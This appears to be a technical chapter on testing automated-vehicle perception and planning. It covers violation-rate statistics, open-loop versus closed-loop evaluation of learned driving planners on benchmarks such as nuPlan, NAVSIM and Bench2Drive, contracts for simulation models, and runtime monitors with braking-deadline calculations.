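Some perception requirements depend on how the car is driven, even though this is not obvious. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) presents a logic for requirements on perception and a program that checks them on recorded data. One requirement is that a detected object receives a class within one second and then keeps it. In a six-frame KITTI sequence, a detector breaks this rule by labelling a cyclist as a pedestrian in the third frame. Another requirement is that each car's outline in the image overlaps its earlier position by at least 10 per cent for at least three frames. A recording can show whether this held on one drive, but outlines move further between frames when the relative motion is faster, so a more aggressive planner could break the requirement with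 the same camera and detector. The program also found inconsistent labels in public datasets. Testers have to correct such mistakes before they use the labels to demonstrate a violation rate well below 1 per cent.

### How many encounters a rate requires

Set the driver aside for a moment and suppose that the recorded encounters are independent and have the right mix. A component that breaks its contract with probability p per encounter gets through n encounters without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below p, testers need this probability to be at most 0.05, which gives

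n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

About 300 encounters with no violations therefore support a violation rate of at most 0.01 per encounter. If testers see one violation, they need about 475. The strictest limit in the risk norm discussed earlier, 0.000001 per encounter for impacts above 40 km/h, requires about 3 million encounters with no violations.

Testing a component over 1/p encounters is not enough, even though a component at the limit would break its contract once in that many on average. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that an unsafe system passes such a test with probability at least e⁻², or 13.5 per cent. The probability is higher for a component at the limit, since one that fails in 1 per cent of encounters gets through 100 of them without a failure 37 per cent of the time.

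Testers have to count encounters rather than frames, because errors tend to persist from one frame to the next. Krook and colleagues assume one natural encounter per 1,000 hours on urban roads at 50 km/h, so collecting 300 encounters would take 300,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would collect them in a month but would need more than 800 years to collect 3 million.

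Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using redundant sensors to reduce the data needed. They aim for a fatality probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour and say that about 10⁵ hours of offline data suffice for sensing. The arithmetic works if failures are independent. Two subsystems that each fail in one hour out of 32,000 would then both fail in about one hour out of a billion, and 95,000 hours without a failure would support the 1-in-32,000 rate for each subsystem. But fog can degrade a camera and a lidar together, and a planner that follows closely leaves both with little time. Testers would have to show that joint failures are as rare as the multiplication implies, and 10⁵ hours without a joint failure are too few to show that directly.

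### From the recorded rate to the deployed rate

*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) points out that the errors of vision systems can be strongly biased and can depend on the state of the vehicle. Different drivers can put the vehicle in different states, so an error rate recorded under one driver may not apply to another. Testers therefore need a way to convert one rate into the other.

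Let P_rec(τ) be the probability of a trace τ when the recorded driver is in control, P_new(τ) its probability when the new planner is, and C the largest value of P_new(τ)/P_rec(τ) over all traces. If V is the set of traces on which the component breaks its contract, then

P_new(V) = Σ P_new(τ) ≤ Σ C × P_rec(τ) = C × P_rec(V),

where both sums run over the traces in V. The deployed violation rate is at most C times the recorded rate.

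C can be large even when the two drivers behave almost alike. The probability of a trace is the product, over its steps, of the probability of the driver's action and the probability of the surroundings' response. If the surroundings respond to the same action in the same way for both drivers, the response probabilities cancel in the ratio of the two trace probabilities, leaving only the action probabilities. Suppose the new planner is at most 1.1 times as likely as the recorded driver to choose any given action. A five-second encounter at ten steps per second has 50 steps, so C can reach 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The table shows how this affects the evidence needed for a deployed rate of 0.01.

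| Largest ratio per step | C over 50 steps | Recorded rate needed | Encounters needed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 300 |
| 1.01 | 1.6 | 0.006 | 490 |
| 1.05 | 11.5 | 0.0009 | 3,400 |
| 1.1 | 117 | 0.00009 | 35,000 |
| 1.2 | 9,100 | 0.000001 | 2.7 million |

Few components will reach the bound, because it covers the worst case, in which every violation falls on the traces that the new planner favours most. Testers can get a tighter estimate if they know which features of an encounter affect the errors. They group the recorded encounters by those features, measure the violation rate in each group, and average the rates, weighting each group by how often it will occur under the new planner.

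For example, call an encounter "fast" if the car is still above 40 km/h when the pedestrian is 20 metres away. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 recorded encounters are fast, and that the detector breaks its contract in 2 per cent of those and 0.1 per cent of the rest. The recorded rate is then 0.14 per cent. If the new planner makes 10 per cent of encounters fast, C is 5 and the bound is 0.69 per cent, which exceeds a sensing budget of 0.6 per cent. Recombining the two groups' rates in the new proportions gives only 0.29 per cent. However, the 2 per cent comes from four violations in 200 encounters. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate for fast encounters could be about 4.5 per cent, which would raise the total to 0.54 per cent. Recording more fast encounters would reduce this uncertainty far more than recording another 10,000 ordinary ones. The method also assumes that, within each group,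 the detector fails equally often regardless of who or what is driving.

The old recordings cannot supply the proportions under the new planner. Finding them requires simulating the planner in a loop to measure how fast it approaches pedestrians. The simulation can be crude, with rectangles for cars and no camera images, because it only has to supply distances and speeds, while the recordings supply the detector's errors.

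Where the recordings have no coverage, P_rec(τ) is 0 and C is infinite. Testers can then separate the uncovered traces, U, from the rest:

P_new(V) ≤ C × P_rec(V) + P_new(U),

with C now taken over the covered traces only. For the planner in the opening section that closed a 30-metre gap at 1 metre per second, every deployed trace soon leaves the recorded range. P_new(U) is 1 and the recordings prove nothing, however many hours they contain. If a planner leaves the recorded range in one encounter out of 1,000, testers have to add 0.001 to the violation rate, and they can learn that figure only from the loop.

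### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar inputs

A planner trained to copy human drivers can leave the recorded range through its own small errors. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of such errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose that a planner disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered, that it drives for T steps, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. In the form given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the expected total cost J then satisfies

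J(planner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple explanation. The planner makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it never recovers, it makes a mistake at all T − t + 1 remaining steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 50, an open-loop check finds 0.05 mistakes per encounter on average, while a planner that never recovers makes about 1.25, or 25 times as many. The theorem's upper bound is 2.5, and Ross and colleagues note that total error does grow quadratically with T in some problems.

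The bound is much tighter if testers measure ε in the situations the planner itself creates. Ross and colleagues prove that the cost is then at most J(expert) + uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. The lane-keeping loop recovers this way as long as its loop factor is below 1.

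Ross and colleagues developed an algorithm called DAgger to obtain such data. The current planner drives, an expert says what to do in each situation that arises, and the next planner trains on these answers and all earlier data. The labels are useful to a tester because they come from situations that the planner's own driving led to. Collecting them requires running the planner in the loop, and on a public road a safety driver has to intervene before the planner's mistakes cause crashes.

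*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* later proved that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if the learner can interact with its environment during training. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructed problems in which the errors of smooth learned policies grow exponentially with the number of steps.

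Open-loop checks are therefore better at rejecting a planner than at approving one. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) compared offline tests on fixed inputs with online tests in the loop, using networks that steer a car. Large prediction errors offline always led to severe safety violations online, but many online violations did not show up offline. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists the difference in situations as one reason open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) finds a strong correlation between the scores, but with clear reversals in rank.

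### When the surroundings respond

So far, the surroundings have responded to a given action in the same way in the recordings and on the road. The car's own choices still changed what happened. Machine-learning researchers study this effect under the name performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use, and define the loss of a model θ′ on data produced under θ as

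DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(Z; θ′)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss on one data point.

In this notation, testing a new planner θ′ on the logs of an old planner θ measures DPR(θ, θ′), while the car's safety in service depends on DPR(θ′, θ′). Retraining on fresh logs moves the two closer. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on its own logs returns the same model. They prove that retraining converges to such a model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data change little when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to a broad class of online learning algorithms, regardless of how the data respond to the model.

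A stable model is not necessarily the best one or a safe one. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, forecasting a coin's bias changes that bias. With a base bias of 0.2 and a shift of 0.2 times the forecast, retraining settles on a forecast of 0.25, but a forecast of 0.33 has a lower error because it makes the coin more predictable. For a planner, stability means only that its logs have become a representative sample of its own driving.

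Perdomo and colleagues measure the change in the data by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the data points must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. This helps in some cases where C is infinite. Suppose the recorded driver always kept a gap of 30 metres and the new planner always keeps 29. No recorded trace matches a deployed one, but the distance between the distributions is only one metre. If the average position error changes by at most 2 centimetres per metre of gap, it can rise by at most 2 centimetres. The argument works for averages that change gradually, but a contract that is either kept or broken may fail suddenly, for example at 29.5 metres.

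The pedestrian half of M2 is harder to check, because the people in D(θ) decide for themselves how to respond. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) starts from conformal prediction, which turns recorded errors into a guarantee. For each recorded pedestrian, the method takes the largest distance between the predicted and the actual path. It then picks a radius large enough to cover, say, 95 per cent of these distances, and the car stays outside that radius around the next prediction. The guarantee requires the next pedestrian to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Data on people crossing in front of a slow car do not meet this requirement once the car accelerates.

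The dependence is circular because the radius determines how the car drives, the car's driving changes what pedestrians do, and their behavior determines the radius. Even a change meant to make the car safer can invalidate the data. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes a controller that calibrates its safety margin on recordings made without one. Once the controller applies the margin, other road users react differently, and the calibration no longer describes them.

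Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the driving policy in small steps. They assume that a pedestrian's path shifts by at most a constant β times the change in the car's commands, and they add that shift to the radius before each update. If the current recordings support a radius of 1.2 metres and the next update can shift pedestrians by at most 0.3 metres, the car plans with 1.5 metres, drives, records again and recalculates the radius. Each round tests the current policy in the loop. With the added shift, its recordings are also valid for the next policy, but not for later ones.

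The correction for limited data requires more than 921 runs per update for a 5 per cent failure probability at 99 per cent confidence, and more than 23,000 for 1 per cent. The constant β is a bigger difficulty, because it exists only if people respond smoothly, and somebody has to know its value. A person at the kerb who sees the car slow a little less than expected may wait or may run, and those two paths are metres apart. The method is a reasonable way to reuse recordings after a small update to a familiar driving style, but for a new planner that nobody has driven near pedestrians, the only starting point it offers is a radius that is safe for any behaviour of the car.

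### Sorting an assumption

Engineers can ask the following questions about each condition in a contract, in this order, and stop at the first one that settles it.

1. Does the condition concern something that happens in response to the car's own actions? If so, it is closed-loop only, because a recording contains the response to a different action.
2. Can the way the car drives change how often the condition fails? If not, it is open-loop. Rain is an example, though the recordings still need the right share of rainy days.
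3. Can testers cover every input for which the condition has to hold, including every input that the loop can reach? If so, it is open-loop, and it does not matter who produced the inputs.
4. Do the recordings contain every kind of encounter that the car will bring about, and can testers bound C or recombine the rates by group? If so, it is open-loop with conditions. If not, it is closed-loop only for the encounters that are missing.

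| Condition | Class | What the testers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| M1: brake fully when "safe" fails | Open-loop (question 3) | Generate inputs for which "safe" fails, including the planner's memory if it has one |
| M2: the car does not roll backwards | Closed-loop only (question 1) | Test the planner and brakes together on slopes |
| M2: pedestrian speed, people unaware of the car | Open-loop (question 2) | Measure it on the roads in the operational design domain |
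| M2: pedestrian speed, people reacting to the car | Closed-loop only (question 1) | Drive near people under supervision and change the planner in small steps |
| M3: limit on the sensing error | Open-loop with conditions (question 4) | Match the recorded distances, speeds and viewpoints to the new planner's |
| M4: acceleration follows the request | Closed-loop only (question 1) | Send realistic brake requests on a test track |

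Simulators can split the loop in the same way. *DriveE2E* (2025) replays the recorded paths of other road users but generates new sensor images from wherever the tested car goes. If the images are realistic enough, such a test can show how M3 holds up at the distances and speeds a new planner chooses. It cannot show how pedestrians react, because they walk the same path whatever the car does.

The sorting agrees with Krook and colleagues on M1 and M4. For M3, it replaces their proviso with a stricter one. Recordings that satisfy M2 are enough only if they also contain the encounters that the new planner will produce and testers know the proportions in which those encounters will occur. Testers can reuse the images when the planner changes, as Krook and colleagues hope, but they have to recalculate the violation rate.

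## Testing learned planners on recordings and in the loop

Researchers have tested the same planners in both open and closed loop to find out how well open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving. Their studies also show which details matter in setting up a closed-loop test.

### Prediction error and driving ability

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer a car from camera images in the simulator CARLA. The networks differed in design, training method and amount of training data (0.2 to 80 hours). The open-loop score was the difference between a network's steering angle and an automated expert's on recorded drives. For the closed-loop score, each network steered the car on 25 trips while the expert controlled the throttle and brake.

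In a town and weather absent from the training data, the correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of completed trips was only 0.39, even among the better half of the networks, so the error accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in success. Of two networks with the same error, 0.0066, one completed 1 of its 25 trips and the other completed 14. A short mistake can end a trip while barely changing the average error. One network's predictions were about as accurate as those of a network that completed most trips, but it crashed every time, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

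Adding side cameras to the recordings raised the correlation more than changing the error formula did. With two extra cameras, pointing 30 degrees to the left and right, the correlation reached 0.77. These cameras show roughly what the car would see after turning away from the expert's path, so they cover some of the situations that a network's own mistakes create. Including random disturbances to the car's controls in the recorded drives raised the correlation to 0.54. With only the front camera and no disturbances, the best alternative formula gave a correlation of 0.65.

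A planner can do well in open loop without looking at the road. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave a small network only the car's own motion and a command to turn or go straight, and tested it on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Over the next three seconds, its planned paths were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a full planner with cameras. When they replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, its object detection failed completely, but its average distance from the human path rose only to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed reported to VAD raised that distance to 3.19 metres.

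In 73.9 per cent of the nuScenes data the car drives straight ahead, so a planner that continues as before is usually right. The recordings probably also help when a human driver brakes for a pedestrian, because the car's deceleration appears in the planner's input and the planner can continue the braking without detecting anyone. In the loop, no human driver brakes first, so the planner has to detect the pedestrian itself. A test with blank images is easy to run and exposes a planner that ignores the perception its contract depends on.

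Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that planners with higher open-loop scores can have lower closed-loop scores. They used nuPlan, a simulator that builds 15-second scenarios from 1,300 hours of recorded driving and gives each planner the true positions of other road users. All scores range from 0 to 100.

| Driver | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
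|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rule-based) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open continues the car's recent motion along the lane centre and ignores other road users. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula over twenty years old for following the car ahead. IDM loses open-loop points whenever it makes a safe choice that the human did not, such as taking another lane. PDM-Open predicts the human's choice well, but in the loop it extrapolates its own small errors and can leave the road. Tuning a planner to the open-loop score can therefore make it drive worse. When Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s², its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its score in reactive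 traffic fell from 77 to 54.

### Scores that simulate the plan

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced an open-loop score that does not compare the plan with a human's. The planner receives real sensor data from one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A program then moves the car along that path with a simple vehicle model, while everyone else follows their recorded paths. The score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12,

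where NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time to a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. The planner never sees the result of its plan, so the check is still open-loop, although it does simulate the car's own movement.

To test the score, the NAVSIM team ran 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners on 396 nuPlan scenarios. Their score matched nuPlan's closed-loop score better than nuPlan's own open-loop score did, both overall and within each of five planner types. The 114 learned planners are variants of two designs, differing in inputs, size and training data, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Agreement improved when the team simulated the plan for up to eight seconds instead of two. It also improved when they shortened the closed-loop run from 15 seconds to four, because a planner's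 first plan reveals less about a longer drive.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends this kind of test to views that the recording does not contain. Before the test, a program generates images from positions near the recorded car using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs and can draw them from a new viewpoint. These added views serve much the same purpose as the side cameras of 2018. Across 83 planners, the results correlated strongly with closed-loop results.

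The most recent comparison, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, uses published results from NAVSIM and from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA. Only eight planners had complete results on both. The overall NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score, where 1 would mean that both scores put the planners in the same order. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone, but only 0.45 for the collision sub-score.

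The rankings of eight planners on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive differ in the order of three of the 28 pairs. SafeDrive had the best collision sub-score and came third overall on NAVSIM, but fifth on Bench2Drive. The top two planners on NAVSIM swapped places on Bench2Drive.

A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.90, and about −0.4 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.45. The sample is large enough to show that NAVSIM orders planners better than chance, but too small to show that the collision sub-score is a poor predictor. The eight collision sub-scores lie between 97.8 and 99.5, so small differences decide their order. Repeated Bench2Drive runs of one planner can differ by about five points, more than the 2.3 points between the planners in third and fourth place.

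The study cites work at Waymo that found open-loop error and closed-loop failures follow a regular curve within one family of designs, but not across families. Open-loop scores may therefore be more useful to a team comparing versions of its own planner than to a team choosing between suppliers.

### Why a good ranking does not establish a violation rate

Even a high correlation between two rankings of planners cannot show that a planner meets its violation budget. The budget limits the absolute rate of violations, but the planners' order could stay the same if every planner had a hundred times as many collisions.

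The scores also mix safety with other goals. Bench2Drive multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that completes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without hitting anyone. The correlation of 0.45 relates a collision sub-score to this mixture of progress and infractions, so it does not measure how well NAVSIM predicts closed-loop collisions. The study attributes SafeDrive's drop to penalties for slow driving, but it also states that the protocol it used reports slow driving separately, so this explanation is doubtful.

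*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a correction step to existing planners. In its tests on 36 routes, choosing between two versions by driving score would have meant picking the one that collided more often. The full version scored 63.57, with 3.18 collisions per kilometre. Without the term that rewards progress, the score fell to 53.13 and collisions fell to 0.79 per kilometre. These rates come from only ten and two collisions, so the fourfold difference is uncertain.

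Benchmark collision rates are not estimates of collision rates on real roads. Even with the correction step, VAD had 5.62 collisions per kilometre over 220 routes, far more than a car would have in ordinary traffic.

### Replayed and reactive traffic

In a closed-loop simulation, the tester has to choose how other road users behave. They can follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, which is called log replay, or a model can move them in response to the car, which is called reactive traffic.

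Replay can produce false alarms. If the tested car brakes where the human driver did not, the replayed car behind drives into it. NAVSIM therefore does not count certain collisions from behind, so its collision score cannot detect a planner that brakes needlessly in front of other drivers. Replay can also hide danger. A narrow cut-in may look harmless because the car behind keeps to its recorded path, whereas a real driver might brake sharply or swerve into someone else.

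Reactive traffic avoids these problems only if the model responds as people do. In nuPlan, the reactive vehicles use IDM, which sets their acceleration to

dv/dt = a(1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²).

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the desired gap. The constants a and δ set how strongly the vehicle accelerates. Suppose a = 1 m/s² and the vehicle is at its target speed. If the tested car cuts in and leaves half the desired gap, the formula gives braking of 4 m/s². At a quarter of the gap, it gives 16 m/s², about twice what a car can manage on a dry road. The simulated driver also reacts at once and is never distracted. Unless the simulator limits the braking, an aggressive planner can pass the test because the vehicle behind it brakes harder than a real car could.

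The choice of traffic model can also favour particular planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan benchmark paper, acknowledges that IDM planners may have an unfair advantage when the surrounding traffic follows a similar model.

The recorded human path scores 94 in replayed traffic but only 80 among IDM vehicles, so the IDM vehicles behave differently enough from the real ones to spoil a drive that went well. This is only indirect evidence that IDM is unrealistic, because the replayed human cannot adjust to the changed traffic as a real driver would. The NAVSIM paper reports that switching from replayed to IDM traffic hardly affected how well open-loop scores matched closed-loop ones. That is reassuring for rankings, but it does not show that either kind of traffic produces the right number of collisions.

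*DriveE2E* uses replayed traffic in its 800 scenarios, which are drawn from roadside cameras at 15 junctions in Beijing. It argues that current reactive models can behave unstably at crowded junctions and that researchers lack robust criteria for realistic interaction. This caution is reasonable, but a team should still test with both replayed and reactive traffic and look closely at encounters where the results differ, because those outcomes depend on an assumption about how other people behave. nuPlan's reactive mode covers only other vehicles, so a contract about pedestrians' reactions needs a separate model.

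### Generated camera images

nuPlan provides the planner with correct positions, so it cannot reveal a failure that begins with a missed pedestrian. To test perception and planning together, the simulator has to generate a new image each time the car moves. The detector may then fail because the image looks artificial, or succeed because the simulated scene is cleaner than a real street.

Testers can measure this by recreating a drive they have already recorded. *Cam2Sim* (2026) does so for a 450-metre residential street in Munich with three bends and parked cars. It compares the real drive with two simulations, one using CARLA's ordinary graphics and one using images from Gaussian splatting. To apply the same method to a perception contract, testers run the detector on the real and generated images from the same positions and compare its errors frame by frame. If the detector misses a pedestrian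 for half a second in the real images but never in the generated ones, the violation rate measured in simulation will be too low.

A closed-loop test matters most where the planner leaves the recorded path, so agreement along that path is not enough. A few extra recordings with the car half a metre to either side, or at a higher speed, would show how quickly the images get worse.

### Choosing the encounters

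Finding violations and estimating their rate require different test scenarios. Difficult scenarios are best for finding violations. On ordinary recordings, a planner that keeps its speed and direction constant scores 79 on NAVSIM, compared with 91 for human drivers. NAVSIM therefore removed scenes in which this planner scored above 80, which lowered the planner's score to 22.

The team also removed scenes in which the human driver scored below 80, to exclude labelling errors and ensure that an acceptable solution existed. This is sensible for a competition, but it may remove real near misses. DriveE2E similarly discarded scenarios with low quality scores, which depended partly on whether road users obeyed traffic rules. A safety test needs scenarios in which road users break those rules, such as a pedestrian crossing on red. Before accepting a benchmark's scenarios, a team should find out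 which ones its filter removed and restore any within the operational design domain.

Estimating a rate requires a representative sample, or samples from known groups that testers can weight in the right proportions. Within each group, testers can vary the pedestrian's starting time, speed and visibility at random. They should make these choices before they see the planner's results. If they search for crashes and report the share of runs that crashed, that share mainly reflects how well they searched.

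A run in which "safe" always holds gives no evidence about M1, so testers should count how often "safe" failed and use that count as the denominator.

### Recording the assumption and the guarantee separately

A single pass or fail result for the contract doesn't show whether the contract passed vacuously, meaning only because the assumption failed. The log should record the assumption and the guarantee separately, and continue to record both after the assumption has failed.

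The contract for the planner in the earlier example assumes a gap of at least 20 metres. Here, it guarantees that the planner does not hit the car ahead. Testers run 1,000 encounters twice from the same starting situations, once with a cautious reference driver and once with the new planner. The numbers are invented.

| Result | Reference driver | New planner |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption held, no collision | 940 | 690 |
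| Assumption held, collision | 10 | 7 |
| Assumption failed, no collision | 48 | 280 |
| Assumption failed, collision | 2 | 23 |
| Contract satisfied | 990 | 993 |
| All collisions | 12 | 30 |

The new planner satisfies its contract more often but has more than twice as many collisions. When the assumption holds, both drivers collide in roughly 1 per cent of encounters. The new planner has more collisions overall because it lets the gap close more often.

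Running each encounter once with each driver helps to explain these failures. If the gap falls below 20 metres with both drivers, the traffic probably caused it. If it does so only with the new planner, the planner's own driving caused it, and the assumption is output-dependent. The log should also record when each condition first failed, because a cut-in at second three can lead to a collision at second six, and a log of only the final moments would omit the cut-in. Progress should go in a separate column so that arriving sooner cannot offset a collision.

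### Contracts for simulation models

The simulator has its own assumptions, and in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024) propose writing them as contracts too. A simulation model's assumption is the set of conditions under which its developers consider it valid, and its guarantee is its accuracy under those conditions. Each test case also has a contract, whose assumption describes the conditions in the scenario and whose guarantee is how accurate the simulated result must be for the verdict to count.

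Suppose a test checks whether a car stops for a pedestrian on a wet road, and the simulated stopping distance must be correct to within 0.5 metres. A simple vehicle model may be that accurate only on dry roads. A more detailed model covers wet roads but takes longer to run. Braun and colleagues compose the contracts of all the models in the simulation and check whether the combined contract refines the test-case contract, which means that it accepts every condition in the test and guarantees at least the required accuracy. The simple model fails this check, so the program tries the detailed one. If several combinations pass, the team can use the fastest.

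When no available model fits, an operation called the quotient calculates what a new one would have to do. For a test-case contract (A, G) and an existing model with contract (A₁, G₁), the missing model's contract is

assumption: A ∩ G₁
guarantee: (A₁ ∩ G) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₁).

The new model's contract assumes that the test conditions hold and that the existing model is accurate. It requires the new model to make the test result accurate enough and to keep the existing model within the conditions where it is valid.

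The model's stated accuracy also affects whether a test counts as a pass. If the simulated car stops 0.3 metres before the pedestrian and the model is accurate to 0.5 metres, the real car might have hit them. Testers can count a pass only if the simulated car stops at least 0.5 metres away.

Checking the vehicle model's valid range before a run may not be enough, because the model's inputs include the planner's brake requests. Unusually hard braking can take the model outside that range, and can also break the assumption in the planner's own contract. Braun and colleagues therefore derive monitors from the contracts to flag any moment when a model leaves its valid range. A flagged run is inconclusive. Testers should report the number of flagged runs and repeat them with a better model or on a track, because dropping them would remove the hardest braking from the results.

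The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment. It requires someone to write a contract for every model and every test case. It also assumes that connecting models introduces no new errors, and it does not yet handle probabilities, which learned components need. Traffic models may be the hardest to cover, because engineers can measure stopping distance on a track but have no comparable reference for how a pedestrian would have reacted to a car that was not there.

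### Dividing simulation, track and road time

The tests that use the fewest resources should come first, because each can reject a planner before the more demanding tests begin. The NAVSIM team recommends using closed-loop simulators such as CARLA alongside its benchmark.

| Stage | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings and generated inputs | A planner that breaks a written rule such as M1 or ignores its cameras | The effects of the planner's own actions |
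| Pre-generated views near the recorded path | A planner that responds badly to a small deviation | Errors that build up over time, and other people's reactions |
| Closed-loop simulation without images | A planner that too often breaks its own assumptions | Perception errors |
| Closed-loop simulation with images | Perception and planning that fail in combination | Whether real images cause the same errors |
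| Test track | Brakes or vehicle models that miss their stated accuracy | Rare events and natural behaviour |
| Supervised road driving | A wrong model of how people usually respond | Rare violations |

Suppose a team runs 10,000 simulated encounters, does 60 track runs and drives 2,000 hours on urban roads. If the planner commits no violations in simulation, the team can be 95 per cent confident that its violation rate in the simulated world is below about 0.0003 per encounter. After 60 track runs without a failure, the team can only conclude, at the same confidence, that the rate is below 5 per cent. At the exposure Krook and colleagues assume for 50 km/h roads, the car would encounter a pedestrian in its way about twice in 2,000 hours.

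The simulated figure must also allow for encounters that the simulator models incorrectly. If 1 per cent of encounters fall outside the simulator's contract, and any of them could involve a violation that the simulation misses, the bound becomes 0.0003 + 0.01, or 1.03 per cent. Ten times as many simulated runs would lower it only to about 1.003 per cent, so the team would do better to improve the simulator than to add runs.

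Track runs are most useful for encounters in which the simulated car stopped with little room to spare or a model neared the edge of its valid range. On the road, the team can record ordinary interactions, without waiting for a pedestrian to step out, and compare how people wait, hurry or change direction as the car approaches with how the simulated pedestrians behave. Even with 60 successful track comparisons, the team cannot claim that the vehicle model is accurate in more than about 95 per cent of such runs. To meet a 1 per cent budget, it therefore also needs a physical argument that the model holds between the tested points, or a lower speed limit that leaves more room for the model's errors.

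## Monitoring the assumptions in operation

Some assumptions will fail on the road however much a team tests, and the car then has to detect the failure and respond in time. A runtime monitor is a program that checks an assumption or a guarantee while the system runs. To build one, engineers choose quantities the car can measure, limit the delay between a failure and the alarm, and decide what the car does after an alarm.

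### A deadline for the warning

A detector violates the sensing contract M3 by missing a pedestrian. The car cannot measure its own misses, so a monitor might compare the camera with the lidar and raise an alarm when only the lidar detects someone for five frames in a row. At ten frames per second, this takes up to half a second.

Suppose the car is driving at 70 km/h towards a pedestrian who is standing in the road. The brakes need 0.2 seconds to take hold and then slow the car at b = 7 m/s². The warning is in time only if the lidar first detects the pedestrian at a distance of at least

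d = v²/(2b) + v(t_detect + t_respond) = 27.0 + 19.4 × 0.7 ≈ 41 metres.

If fog limits the lidar's range to 35 metres, the car still hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h, even though the monitor works as designed. If the car were travelling at 63 km/h, the same monitor would react in time to prevent the collision, so the car's top speed in fog has to depend on how quickly the monitor reacts.

An alarm after a single frame would come 0.4 seconds, or almost 8 metres, sooner, but would cause more false alarms. If the sensors disagree by chance in 1 per cent of frames, independently, a one-frame rule produces 360 false alarms an hour, a two-frame rule about four, and a three-frame rule one every 28 hours. In practice, disagreements tend to last longer than they would if frames were independent, for example when spray blinds one sensor, which is a reason to wait for five frames.

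The failed assumption can also change the deadline. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 38 metres to stop, and the warning has to start at 51 metres instead of 41. An engineer who uses the dry-road braking figure to calculate the deadline for a monitor that checks whether the road is dry is relying on the assumption being checked.

The response to a violated assumption needs its own contract, with assumptions that still hold after the violation. For example, a car whose cameras have failed cannot use them to find a parking space. Full braking is a good last resort because it requires little more than working brakes, although it also relies on the driver behind to stop in time.

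### What a monitor can observe

Assumptions differ in how early a monitor can detect that they have failed.

| Assumption | What the monitor can read | When a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| The rain is no heavier than a set limit | Forecast, rain sensor | Often before the trip |
| The gap to the car ahead is at least 20 metres | Radar | As the gap shrinks |
| The car slows as requested (M4) | Wheel speed and brake request | Once the car brakes |
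| The error in a pedestrian's position is small (M3) | The detector's output, a second sensor | Only if the two disagree |
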